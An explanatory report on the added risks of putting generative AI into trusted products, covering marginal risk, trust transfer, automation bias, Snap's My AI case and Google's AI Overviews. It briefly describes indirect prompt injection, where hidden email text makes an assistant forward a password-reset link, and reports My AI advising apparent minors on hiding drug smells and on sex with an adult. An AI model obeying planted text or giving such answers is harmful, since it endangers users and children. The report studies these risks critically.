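# Assessing the risks of adding generative AI to an existing, trusted product

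## What an existing product adds to the risks of a generative model

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images or actions from patterns it learned in large collections of examples. Companies bring these models to the public in two main ways. In a *standalone release*, a company offers the model as a separate product, such as a chatbot app, or to developers through a programming interface. A company can also build the model into a product people already use, called the *host product* or host. The function that uses the model is a *generative feature*. A search engine that writes an answer above its links is a host with a generative feature, and so is an email program that drafts replies.

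The same model can carry quite different risks as a standalone product and as part of an existing one. Most of the evidence on this subject comes from five cases: My AI, a chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat; AI summaries in Google Search and iPhone notifications; assistants in email, office software and browsers; AI-drafted replies to patients in medical records; and the chatbot Grok in the social network X.

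### Threat models and marginal risk

In risk analysis, a *threat model* is a statement of what could be harmed, by whom or by what failure, and how. "The email assistant is unsafe" is too vague to be a threat model. Two specific enough to qualify are: "A thief sends an email with hidden text, and the assistant follows it and forwards a password-reset link" and "A manager misses a deadline because the assistant's summary left it out." Both concern the same assistant, but a defence against the thief's hidden text would not prevent the missed deadline.

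*Marginal risk* is the risk a feature adds beyond what the host product and its alternatives already pose. People found bad medical advice online long before search engines wrote answers, so an assessment that blamed all of it on a generative feature would overstate the feature's effect. The idea became prominent in a debate about whether companies should publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run and modify a copy. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much such models increase the risk of intentional misuse compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. They surveyed seven kinds of misuse and found that most past studies had not made that comparison clearly.

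Their framework has six steps. The analyst specifies the threat model, estimates the risk that exists without the new model, examines existing defences, gathers evidence of added risk, assesses how hard that risk would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainty and assumptions. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) applies this method to products, where a model used in search should be compared with existing web search.

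Suppose a search engine starts to write answers about medicine doses. The threat model might be a parent who reads a wrong dose and gives it to a child. Without the feature, the parent would have picked a page from a list, and some of those pages are wrong too. Existing defences include the ranking system and the display of several results together, which sometimes reveals disagreement. To show marginal risk, the company would need evidence that parents who see the generated answer end up with wrong doses more often than parents who see the list. If they do, the company could withhold generated answers about doses, which is fairly easy to do. An experiment would still leave uncertainty about how parents behave at home with a sick child.

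Kapoor and colleagues wrote about deliberate misuse. For a feature inside a host product, the comparison also has to cover accidents, and the baseline has to include the chatbot the same parent could have opened in another window.

### What the host contributes

An existing product gives a generative model five things that a new chatbot lacks or has to build up: an audience, data and permissions, a channel for output, an accepted role and a reputation.

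People choose to open a chatbot, but a generative feature in an existing product reaches whoever already uses that product, including people who never chose to use AI and may not notice that they are using it. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, describe the generated summaries on Google's results pages as "injected into the default search experience" and cite a company figure of more than 2 billion users. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025 to separate Google's expansion of the feature from changes in what people search for. The number of countries with AI Overviews rose from 7 to 229, and the share of US queries that produced one rose from 42% to 67%. The type of audience also depends on the product. A messaging app may have many teenage users while only clinicians use a records system, and an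 answer that is harmless to a clinician can be dangerous to a teenager.

A host also holds data. A new chatbot has only what its user types or uploads, although conversation histories and files accumulate with use (Zou, 2026, *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*). A model added to an email program may start with ten years of correspondence, and often with permission to send and delete messages. Its mistakes can therefore do more harm. The data also opens a route for attack, because strangers can write into it, which was a much smaller problem when only people read it. In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker plants text in an email, document or web page, and a model that reads the text mistakes it for an instruction.

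The product's channel determines where the model's output goes next. Text in a chatbot's window stays there until somebody copies it. A social network can show a generated image to thousands of people within minutes, and a phone can display a generated summary on its lock screen that its owner didn't request. An average error rate does not fully capture this difference. A public post with 100,000 readers may be as likely to contain an error as each of 100,000 private answers, but an error in the post reaches all its readers at once.

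A product's accepted role is what people take it to be for. They read a reference work for facts, confide in a private conversation, and expect a professional tool to meet the standards of the profession. A generated sentence takes on some of the role of the place where it appears. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) measured one part of this in an experiment with 4,927 American adults. Some participants were told that text from Google's AI Overviews was produced by AI, while others read identical text labeled as ordinary search results. The ordinary search label raised trust by 0.043 points on a 7-point scale and willingness to share the text by 0.141. Both effects are small, and the effect on trust did not hold up in one of the paper's robustness checks. Source links, which readers expect of a reference work, raised trust in the AI text by 0.091 points, about twice as much as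 the label did, and broken or irrelevant links raised it as much as valid ones.

Reputation is harder to separate from quality. Jansen, Zhang and Schultz (2008), in *The Effect of Brand on the Evaluation of IT System Performance*, tried to isolate it by showing 32 participants identical search results under the logos of Google, Yahoo, MSN and an unknown search engine of their own. Participants rated the links' relevance on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.42 under Yahoo's logo and 0.32 under the unknown one, a gap of about a quarter of the overall average. But the differences between brands were not statistically significant, and Google scored only about average even though 31 of the 32 participants used it. The experiment therefore hints at a brand effect but doesn't establish one.

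A newer survey is larger but provides less direct evidence, because it covers AI assistants themselves rather than features inside other products. In June 2026 Zou, who works for the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Among respondents who knew of Google's Gemini but did not use it, 60% ranked it among the three platforms they trusted most. The equivalent figure for OpenAI's ChatGPT was 54%. Zou thinks it plausible that both benefit from their makers' brands. Anthropic's Claude, which fewer people know, got 41% from non-users who knew of it and 76% from its users, so experience also builds trust.

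### Trust transfer

A product's reputation affects a new feature only if users extend their trust in the product or its brand to the feature, which is called *trust transfer*. Information systems researchers developed the idea for online shopping, when many web shops were unknown to their visitors. Stewart and Zhang (2002), in *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of the Nature and Direction*, define it more generally as a person basing her initial trust in an unknown target on its relationship with something she already trusts.

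The explanation comes from social psychology. When people see several organisations as one group, they quickly form an impression of the group and interpret later information to fit it. A good opinion of one member therefore spreads to the others. Stewart and Zhang measured how strongly people saw two organisations as a group by how much they thought the organisations interacted and how similar they thought the organisations were.

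Participants shopping for a laptop visited the website of a computing magazine that people tended to trust and the site of a vendor they did not know. Some saw a link presenting the other company as a partner, some saw one presenting it as an advertiser, and some saw no link. In a pretest with 114 participants, those who saw either link perceived more interaction between the two companies. Perceived interaction raised trust in the unknown vendor, with a coefficient of 0.21. If this coefficient is standardised, as is usual, one standard deviation more perceived interaction goes with about a fifth of a standard deviation more trust. Perceived similarity had no detectable effect. Trust in the vendor predicted intention to buy, with a coefficient of 0.29.

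These effects are modest and come from a pretest. But a generative feature is tied much more closely to its host product than a laptop vendor is to a magazine that links to it. It appears in the same window, under the same logo and behind the same login, and many users may never form a separate opinion of the model. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) apply the theory to generative systems and argue that trust in familiar things such as phones and search engines can carry over before users have any direct experience of the new system. They also cite earlier work in which trust carried over more strongly between similar tasks.

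That last point is a problem for companies, because designers usually give a generative feature a task close to the host product's own. A written answer in a search engine, for example, looks like another search result. But a model that writes answers fails in different ways from a system that ranks pages, so twenty years of good rankings are poor evidence that the answers are reliable. A clear label might slightly weaken the transfer of trust, since Li and Aral's participants were a little less willing to share a text when they knew that AI had produced it.

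### Automation bias

Unlike trust, which is a belief about a feature, *automation bias* is a behavior in which people accept the feature's output without the checking that would have caught its error. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA from the late 1990s, distinguishes two forms. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong directive without verifying it, or despite contrary evidence.

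Skitka had 80 students work through simulated flights. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. Skitka told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong recommendation for another six.

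Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not flag, while students without an aid missed 0.18 of them. When the aid gave a wrong directive, students followed it in an average of 3.92 of six cases, although the correct information was on the same screen.

The students made these errors even though they underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. They followed it despite their doubts, which is discouraging for companies that rely on small print about possible mistakes. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it.

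Similar errors can occur with generative features. Someone who reads a summary and never opens the email makes an omission error if the summary leaves out the deadline. A nurse who sends a drafted reply with a wrong dose makes a commission error. Checking also tends to take more effort than it did in the simulator, where a glance was enough. To check a summary, the user has to read the original, which is the work the feature was meant to save. Aral and colleagues describe two randomised experiments in which search tools based on language models halved the time people spent on a task. People were about as accurate as with traditional search when the model was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong.

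Behaviour on real search pages is consistent with this but does not prove it. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports browsing data from March 2025. For the study's baseline type of query, when an AI Overview appeared, the odds that a user clicked on a result were about half as high, and the odds that the user ended the session were about 60% higher. Users who left without clicking did not open the sources, but they may not have needed to, or may have ignored the summary. Google also does not choose at random which searches get an AI Overview.

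### A worked example of expected harm

A simple formula puts reach, accuracy and reliance together:

**Expected harms = uses × error rate × share of users who rely without checking × chance of harm once relied on**

The figures below are invented and describe no real product.

| | Standalone chatbot | Host product | Host ÷ standalone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 50,000,000 | 50 |
| Error rate | 2% | 1% | 0.5 |
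| Share who rely without checking | 20% | 60% | 3 |
| Chance of harm once relied on | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| **Expected harms** | **40** | **3,000** | **75** |

The feature in the host makes half as many errors per use but leads to 75 times as much harm. Its greater reach multiplies the harm by 50. Three times the reliance, combined with half the error rate, multiplies it by another 1.5. To bring the total back down to 40 harms with the same reach and reliance, the host's feature could make only one error in 7,500 uses.

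Whether reach should count against a product depends on whose risk is being assessed. For a single user, the relevant comparison is the rate of harm, which is 40 per million uses for the chatbot and 60 per million for the host. Fifty standalone chatbots with a million uses each would together cause 2,000 harms, but nobody would call any one of them especially dangerous. A company or a regulator has reason to look at the total, since a single company's decision puts all 50,000,000 uses at stake. Tests of the model alone mainly provide evidence about the error rate, and researchers dispute how far even those results carry over to a product.

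To get the marginal risk, we have to subtract the harms that would have happened without the feature from the 3,000. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the same 50,000,000 uses of the host without the feature would have led to 2,900 harms through bad web pages. The feature then adds 100 harms. If those uses would have led to 3,500 harms instead, the feature prevents 500.

An estimate of how many users rely on the model without checking should cover only its wrong outputs, since people may catch a glaring error but accept a subtle one. If a better model makes fewer mistakes but the remaining ones are more plausible, the error rate falls while the share of users who accept those errors rises, so the gain is smaller than an accuracy test would suggest.

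The formula does not account for attackers. It treats errors as accidents that occur at a steady rate, but an attacker looks for an input that makes the model fail and tries it where the most people or the most valuable data are. A 1% error rate on ordinary email is little help in predicting how the model will handle an email written to cause an error.

An assessment that considers only users also misses harm to other people. A false statement can damage the person it describes, and a generated sexual image harms the person it depicts, even if they have never used the product. In such cases the user may be the one who does the harm, so the share of users who check the output does not measure the risk.

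Finally, the formula leaves out benefits. In Skitka's experiment, anyone counting only omission and commission errors would have rejected an aid that improved overall performance. Similarly, a medical feature that causes some harms may prevent more.

### How a host can lower the risk

The same closeness between feature and host can make a model safer than it would be as a standalone release. A general chatbot can receive almost any request from almost anyone. A host product can limit a feature to one task, such as drafting replies to appointment requests. It can also restrict access to verified users, such as a hospital's own clinicians, and give the model good sources, like the patient's chart. The company can moderate output before it spreads, or switch the feature off. Kapoor and colleagues list monitoring, moderation and the power to block access among the controls developers lose when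 they publish a model's weights. A company that runs a feature on its own servers keeps these controls, and may already have moderators and a complaints system.

Google applies such controls to AI Overviews. It withholds them on some sensitive topics and has the model write from web pages that the search system retrieves. Xu and colleagues broke the summaries they collected in March and April 2026 into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages it cited. They found 11.0% of the claims unsupported. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1%, and the text the researchers could retrieve did not address the other 7.0%. Earlier audits of language models with web access, which they cite, found that the sources did not fully support between 50% and 90% of statements. Those audits used different questions and units, so the lower rate for AI Overviews is only a rough sign that Google's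 controls help. Better sources alone would probably not remove the remaining errors, because Xu and colleagues found that source quality and the faithfulness of the claims were largely independent.

A host's controls are also easy to loosen. In 2024, AI Overviews appeared for 1% of the Covid queries that Aral and colleagues ran. A year later, they appeared for over 66% of the same queries, so the change came from Google's policy or its technology. Aral and colleagues note that such decisions are rarely announced.

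## Snapchat's My AI, a chatbot placed among teenagers' friends

Companies rarely publish the risk assessments they make before adding a generative feature, but details of Snap's assessment of My AI, which it added to Snapchat in 2023, are public. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, obtained five successive versions of the assessment. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) compares them in detail, with some figures blacked out. My AI was the first generative AI feature inside a major messaging platform in the UK, according to the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023). Snapchat had 21 million monthly users there in May 2023.

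### How My AI worked

My AI appeared at the top of a user's list of chats, above their friends. Users could name it, give it a personality, and send it text, pictures and, later, voice notes. Snap used OpenAI's GPT technology through a programming interface also open to other developers, and added its own instructions and filters.

Snap's early assessments gave the example of a user who asks for the best Mexican food in town. Snap sent OpenAI the question along with earlier queries, a marker showing whether the user was under 18, the user's city if they had shared their location with Snapchat, and Snap's own rules for how My AI should answer. OpenAI's model used all of this to write a reply. Snap then checked the reply against a list of terms and showed an error message if the reply contained any of them. Certain queries brought up vetted information and self-help resources instead.

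Snap also ran its own model to detect commercial intent in queries, such as a question about dinner. When the model detected it, Snap sent the query to Microsoft with the user's age group, an identifier and other technical data, so a single query could pass through three companies. Microsoft produced a matching advertisement, which appeared inside My AI's reply.

### From launch to investigation

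Snap began to consider a generative feature in January 2023. On 24 February it completed its first *data protection impact assessment* (DPIA), which UK and European law requires before a company uses personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. On 27 February it released My AI to subscribers of Snapchat+, a paid service whose members sometimes get new features early. A second DPIA followed on 13 April, and Snap released My AI to all its UK users on 19 April.

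Snap had asked the ICO for a meeting in March and put My AI on the draft agenda, but they met only on 20 April, the day after the full launch. When the ICO asked to see the DPIA, Snap declined, calling it a "live document", and the ICO had to demand it with a formal notice. By the end of May there were four versions of the DPIA.

On 6 October the Commissioner issued a preliminary enforcement notice, which sets out provisional findings and gives the company a chance to answer them. He proposed ordering Snap to stop processing UK users' data for My AI until it had an adequate DPIA, which would have meant withdrawing the chatbot in the UK. Snap submitted a fifth DPIA on 22 November. On 21 May 2024 the Commissioner closed the case without finding a breach.

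### A younger audience than Snapchat's own

Snap gave the ICO several figures for the share of its UK users who were between 13 and 17:

| UK users | Period | Aged 13 to 17 |
|---|---|---:|
| Snapchat, daily | reported in May 2024 | 14.5% |
| Snapchat+ subscribers, daily | March 2023 | 25.5% |
| My AI, daily, while only subscribers had it | 1 March to 18 April 2023 | 35.5% |
| My AI, monthly, in the month of the full launch | April 2023 | 13% |

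The table does not show a trend, because the dates differ and the last row counts anyone who used My AI during the month. But the two middle rows cover nearly the same weeks and the same pool of people. Together they imply that a teenage subscriber was about 1.6 times as likely as an adult subscriber to use My AI on a given day. More than one in three of the chatbot's users were teenagers, compared with the one in seven that someone would have estimated from Snapchat's overall figures.

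The 13% for April may understate how much of My AI's use came from teenagers, because a monthly count gives an adult who sent one message out of curiosity the same weight as a teenager who talked to it every evening. It also represents hundreds of thousands of teenagers, since the ICO wrote of several million My AI users in the UK. The fifth DPIA contained the teenage share of daily users for September 2023, which would show whether the regular audience had stayed so young, but the published decision omits the figure. The decision does show that the number of teenagers using My AI daily had grown since March.

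A company therefore has to measure a feature's audience separately from the host product's, preferably by how often people use the feature. The figures also suggest that a trial among subscribers can differ from a general launch in more than size. Snap's trial reached an unusually young group when the company knew least about how its chatbot behaved.

### What the first four assessments lacked

Article 35(7) of the UK GDPR, the country's general data protection law, requires a DPIA to contain four things:

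1. a systematic description of what the company will do with personal data, and why;
2. an assessment of whether this is necessary and proportionate;
3. an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms;
4. the measures that will address those risks.

The duty fell on Snap, not on OpenAI as the model's supplier, because Snap alone decided how and why My AI used personal data. The Commissioner provisionally found that Snap's first four versions failed on every point.

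The early descriptions did not explain how Snap used conversations to select advertisements, which kinds of data this involved or how long Snap kept each kind. They also omitted the number of users and did not clearly describe the sensitive data that My AI was likely to handle, although Snap's own log of problems with the chatbot gave the Commissioner evidence that it was processing data on users' ethnic origin and sexual orientation. In the fifth DPIA, Snap traced the data step by step through its own systems, OpenAI's and Microsoft's, and listed retention periods. Snap keeps text conversations until the user deletes them or for the lifetime of the account, and the attached technical data for 180 days. The Commissioner insisted on such details because he thought Snap could not assess the risks of holding data without considering how long it held them.

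In the first four versions, Snap assessed the risks in a table of one-word ratings, such as "probable", "significant" and "high", without giving reasons. The Commissioner also found that these versions did not cover advertising to teenagers, large-scale processing of sensitive data, or the chance that young users would not understand what happened to their data. The fifth version covered seven general risks. For each, Snap explained how likely and how severe it was, what measures applied, how much risk remained, and which other measures it had considered and rejected. Snap then assessed the risks to teenagers separately against the 15 principles of the ICO's design code for children's services. It rated the risk that teenagers would misunderstand the use of their data as high before its measures and low after them. For age-inappropriate content, including advertisements, the rating fell from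 high to medium.

One of the seven risks, biased or harmful answers, exists with any chatbot. Others came from adding the chatbot to Snapchat. A user's city, combined with what they wrote to My AI, might help somebody identify them, which could put them in physical danger. People without a subscription could not remove My AI from the top of their chats, and might wrongly assume that it was using their data even if they never wrote to it. Testing OpenAI's model on its own would not have revealed either problem.

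Snap had also written in the early versions that the risks were "compounded" for users aged 13 to 17, but the two versions it completed before its launches included no measures specifically for them, while the fifth had several. Snap marked users as under 18 based on the lower of their declared age and the age it inferred, and used this marker to make My AI answer more carefully on subjects such as alcohol. A notice told teenagers to ask an adult if they were unsure about an answer. Parents could see whether their child was using My AI, and Snap later let them switch it off.

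The first three DPIAs relied on a notice, shown when people first opened My AI, that told them not to share confidential or sensitive information. Snap moved that instruction to a support page in May 2023, while it was still revising the assessment. It did not record why, although it had evidence that people were sharing such information. A revised notice reached iPhones on 18 December and Android phones on 22 December. Anyone reviewing a DPIA should therefore check in the app itself that the listed safeguards are there.

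### Comparing the feature with what Snapchat already did

Under the second requirement, necessity and proportionality, the Commissioner criticised Snap for not considering how My AI differed from Snapchat's existing search function and from ordinary online search services. His objection suggests a technique that is useful well beyond data protection. The assessor picks the existing function closest to the new one and compares what people type in, who receives it, how long the company keeps it and what comes back. The differences show where the old assessment no longer applies. This technique is related to marginal risk assessment, but it can be used before launch, when nobody yet has data on harm.

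The most important difference from search was what people might tell My AI. People usually type only a few words into a search box, but a chatbot with a name, a personality and a memory of earlier conversations encourages them to write more. Snap had described My AI in an internal document of April 2023 as an "AI best friend". In the fifth DPIA, Snap considered whether people would share more sensitive information with My AI than with search, and concluded that "users are likely if anything to be more tentative when using My AI."

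The ICO accepted that Snap had now considered the question, but expressly declined to judge whether its answer was right. Other parts of the same DPIA give reason to doubt that answer. Snap rated it "probable" that My AI would process sensitive data, and listed a risk that teenagers might overshare with it or depend on it for emotional support. These statements can be reconciled with Snap's general conclusion, since adults may be cautious where teenagers are not, and some of the millions of free-text conversations will be sensitive however careful most people are. But the conclusion may well be backwards for teenagers, who made up over a third of My AI's early daily users. Snap could have tested it by counting how many searches and My AI messages contained sensitive information in samples from each age group, although such a study would need its own privacy safeguards.

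The choice of comparison also matters. An engineer might naturally compare My AI with search, because both take a query and return an answer, but to a 14-year-old looking at a list of chats, it most resembles a friend. Snapchat became known for disappearing messages, but Snap keeps what users write to My AI until they delete it. My AI also forwards messages to OpenAI and can reply with an advertisement, which friends don't normally do. Snap argued that keeping some of these data matched what people expect of messaging and camera apps, and the Commissioner made no finding on that claim either. An assessor would do better to compare a new feature with both the function that works most like it and the one that looks most like it to users.

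### Why the Commissioner found no breach

In the preliminary notice, the Commissioner had provisionally found two breaches. One was of Article 36, which requires a company to consult the Commissioner before it starts processing data if its DPIA indicates a high risk that its measures do not reduce. All four early versions of Snap's DPIA recorded the remaining risk to teenagers as "high" and "accepted", and Snap had not consulted the Commissioner.

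Snap argued that the entry was a mistake. In a signed witness statement, a senior executive wrote that the company had held meetings between 22 and 24 February 2023 and had concluded that the risk to children, after its measures, was medium. The first DPIA recorded this wrongly, and the team repeated the error in later versions without noticing. The Commissioner observed that Snap had made this important error four times despite calling its process "careful, thorough and rigorous", but he accepted the explanation. If Snap had really judged the remaining risk to be medium, it had no duty to consult.

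The other provisional breach, of Article 35, was not upheld because an enforcement notice orders a company to put something right, and by May 2024 Snap already had a DPIA that met the requirements. Data protection lawyer Ruth Boardman points out in *ICO's Snap My AI decision has lessons for everyone undertaking DPIAs* that the position is different for penalties for past breaches, such as fines and reprimands. This matters because Article 35 requires the assessment *before* processing begins, and Snap's adequate version came almost nine months after the first launch. The Commissioner made no final finding on whether the earlier versions had been lawful.

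The ICO clearly wanted companies to learn to assess risks properly before launch. In *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), it called the investigation "a warning shot for industry" and mentioned its power to impose fines. The threat of a ban led Snap to rewrite its assessment within seven weeks of the preliminary notice and, soon afterwards, to change the notice that users saw. But My AI remained available to British teenagers throughout, so a cynical company could conclude that it can launch first and write a proper assessment if a regulator objects.

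### What the Commissioner did not judge

The decision concerns the quality of Snap's assessment, not whether My AI was safe. The Commissioner did not rule on whether Snap had a lawful basis for using the data, whether it kept it too long or whether My AI complied with the rest of data protection law. The published decision also contains no measurements of how often the chatbot gave teenagers harmful answers or how often the filters caught those answers.

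This follows partly from the legal standard. The Commissioner cited a High Court ruling that a DPIA requires reasonable judgment based on reasonable enquiry, and fails if the company's approach is demonstrably false or clearly lacking. A company can meet that standard and still misjudge a risk. The "low" and "medium" ratings in the fifth DPIA are Snap's own estimates, and the Commissioner checked that Snap had given reasons for them.

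The Commissioner reads "rights and freedoms" as covering people's general rights, not just their privacy, so a DPIA must also address other kinds of harm. The fifth version of Snap's DPIA therefore included misleading answers and loneliness among its risks. Laws on harmful content impose separate duties on platforms, and those duties matter more in the case of Grok.

### Action in the United States

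American authorities have addressed the question of harm more directly, but there has been no ruling yet. On 16 January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, announced that it had referred a complaint about My AI to the Department of Justice. According to the *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025), the complaint concerned alleged risks and harms to young users, and the investigation arose from a check on whether Snap was complying with a 2014 settlement.

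The FTC did not publish the complaint, so outsiders could not examine its evidence. Two commissioners opposed the referral, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *FTC refers Snap complaint alleging its chatbot harms young users* (2025). One of them, Andrew Ferguson, who became the agency's chairman days later, wrote that the complaint misread the law and conflicted with the constitutional protection of free speech. According to Snap's *2025 Annual Report*, the Department of Justice let its statutory deadline pass and the complaint returned to the FTC, which had taken no further action when Snap wrote the report. The FTC's case page lists only the two statements from January 2025.

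The states have gone further. Utah sued Snap in state court on 30 June 2025 over My AI and over addictive design, drug sales and sexual extortion on Snapchat. In *Utah Sues Snapchat For Unleashing Experimental AI Technology On Young Users* (2025), the Utah Department of Commerce objects that Snap placed the chatbot above users' real friends, switched it on for everyone and did not test it properly. Snap replied that Utah was trying to get around an earlier court ruling, according to the Standard-Examiner's *Utah sues Snapchat claiming its features keep kids addicted*. Snap also sued in federal court over Utah's use of the state's consumer protection laws, but a judge dismissed that suit in March 2026 to avoid interfering with the state's case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Utah Wins Dismissal of Snapchat Suit Over Age-Check Enforcement* (2026), so Utah's case can continue.

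West Virginia filed a similar suit on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat My AI Chatbot* (2026) describes the allegations about My AI, which are only part of the complaint. The state argues that Snap treated the launch to subscribers, thousands of them teenagers, as a test. It also cites test conversations that The Washington Post reported. In one, My AI told a user who claimed to be 15 how to hide the smell of alcohol and marijuana. In another, it gave tips for a romantic first sexual experience to a user who claimed to be 12 and about to meet a 31-year-old man. These conversations prove that such failures were possible, but they are too few to show how common the failures were or whether Snap's later measures prevented them.

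Both states also allege that My AI could use a child's location even when the child had turned on Ghost Mode, a setting that hides a user's location from friends. Snap told the ICO that My AI used only a user's city or region, and only if the user had given the app access to their location. Both accounts may be accurate, because Snap built Ghost Mode to control what friends could see. A teenager who thinks of My AI as another contact could easily assume that the setting covers the chatbot too.

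Neither state has yet proved its allegations in court.

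## AI summaries in Google Search and in iPhone notifications

Google's AI Overviews and Apple's notification summaries appear without users asking for them, in places where people are used to finding facts, whereas My AI answered people who had chosen to write to it. Apple's summaries condense alerts from other companies' apps. Both companies have shown users false statements in these summaries. Researchers have also measured how often Google's summaries are wrong and what readers do with them.

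### How Google produces a summary

Errors can enter at each step of producing an AI summary in Google Search. Google first decides whether a query should get a summary. It then retrieves web pages, and a customised version of its Gemini model writes an answer from them. Finally, Google adds links to sources and usually places the answer at the top of the page.

Some questions rest on a false premise or have no serious answer, and for those a list of links is safer than an AI summary. Google does not publish its criteria for showing a summary, but Xu and colleagues found that queries phrased as questions produced one 64.7% of the time, and other queries 9.5%. They suspect that people who type full questions tend to know less about the subject. If so, summaries appear most often for the readers least able to spot a mistake.

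Retrieval can bring up a page that is wrong, joking or planted. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post about a made-up hot-dog-eating championship, in which he ranked himself first among tech journalists. A day later Google's summary also listed him first, according to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in the Miami Herald. The summary matched its source, so a test that only compared the two would have passed it.

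The model can also misread an accurate page. When asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's own list, which includes him, but answered that there was no record of his induction. When sources disagree, a single answer can hide the disagreement. Google gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, although the museum opened in 1986. One of the pages it linked to, from Wikipedia, contained both years.

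Google places its AI summary above the search results, so people read it first. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, saw a news story that implied the wrestler Hulk Hogan was dead and asked Google when he had died. Google answered in its summary that there were no credible reports of his death, directly above a Daily Mail headline about the death. Punwasi had reason to doubt the summary because he had just read the news. Google can also give a different answer to the same query seconds later, so other people may be unable to reproduce an error that someone reports.

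### The errors of May 2024

Google introduced AI Overviews to all US users in May 2024. People soon shared screenshots of summaries that recommended glue for keeping cheese on pizza and rocks as part of a healthy diet. According to Google's *AI Overviews* (2024), hardly anyone had searched for how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and few web pages treated the question seriously, which Google calls a "data void". One of the few pages on the question was satire that a geological software company had republished. Gizmodo named The Onion as a source of such satire. The glue recommendation came from a joke on a discussion forum.

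A language model on its own would be unlikely to recommend eating rocks. A search engine that links to The Onion does little harm, because a reader who opens the page can see that it is a joke. When Google combined the two, the AI summary left out the name and layout that marked the article as a joke and repeated its advice where users expect to find the answer.

Before launching the feature, Google had testers try to provoke failures, evaluated samples of typical queries, and ran a trial on a share of live searches. But most of the failures it described came from queries that people rarely make, which a sample of typical queries will mostly miss. The launch also changed the queries, because people began typing nonsense in the hope of a funny answer.

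Google made more than a dozen changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, limited the use of satire and user-generated pages, and restricted when summaries appear, including on health topics. The limit on user-generated pages seems to have lasted. In spring 2026, Xu and colleagues found that 14% of the pages cited in summaries came from social networks, forums and video sites, compared with 50% of the first-page results.

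The company also reported breaches of its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with a summary. That figure covers harmful or obscene content, not factual mistakes. Google said the summaries were "on par" in accuracy with featured snippets, the passages it takes from a web page and displays prominently in the results, but it gave no accuracy rate for either.

### Health answers in 2026

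The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) describes summaries that health experts considered dangerous. In one, Google advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Health Tech World's *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026) reports that specialists called this the opposite of standard advice and warned that it could increase patients' risk of dying. Google also wrongly listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. The Eve Appeal, a cancer charity, got different summaries from identical searches. The mental health charity Mind criticised "very dangerous advice" on psychosis and eating disorders.

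According to Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026), Google replied that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that the vast majority of its summaries were factual. It again compared their accuracy with that of featured snippets. Ten days later, *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* (Gregory, 2026) reported that the company had removed some of the summaries. How much this helps depends on whether Google deleted individual answers or changed how it handles a whole class of questions, because patients can phrase the same question in many ways.

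In a later Guardian article, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory accused Google of playing down the notice that medical answers may be wrong. Google has said that its summaries tell people when to seek expert advice.

Journalists look for bad answers, so their examples cannot show how common such answers are. Hu, Baumann and colleagues ran 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care for *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025). When a page showed both an AI Overview and a featured snippet, the two were inconsistent in 33% of cases. This makes Google's usual comparison of the two features less reassuring. If two conflicting answers cannot both be right, the features' error rates on those pages add up to at least 33%. If the features are equally accurate, each is wrong at least one time in six. The true figure could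 be lower, since some conflicts may be differences of detail that a doctor would accept.

Xu and colleagues' results look better for Google. The cited pages supported 94.8% of the claims in health summaries, the highest share of any topic. But the sample included only 74 health summaries, and a claim can match its source and still mislead a patient if the summary leaves out whom the claim applies to.

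### How accurate the summaries are

The most widely reported accuracy figures come from Oumi, an AI startup that tested Google's summaries at the request of The New York Times. It used SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 difficult factual questions with known answers. Oumi found that 85% of the summaries were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

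Google's AI summaries became more accurate between Oumi's two rounds of testing, but they also became harder to check against their linked sources. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) compares results for the 158 questions with usable data from both rounds. The share of correct summaries rose from 89% to 94%, while the share that were both correct and fully supported by the linked sources fell from 52% to 38%. In a larger sample of 1,609 summaries from the second round, 39% met both conditions.

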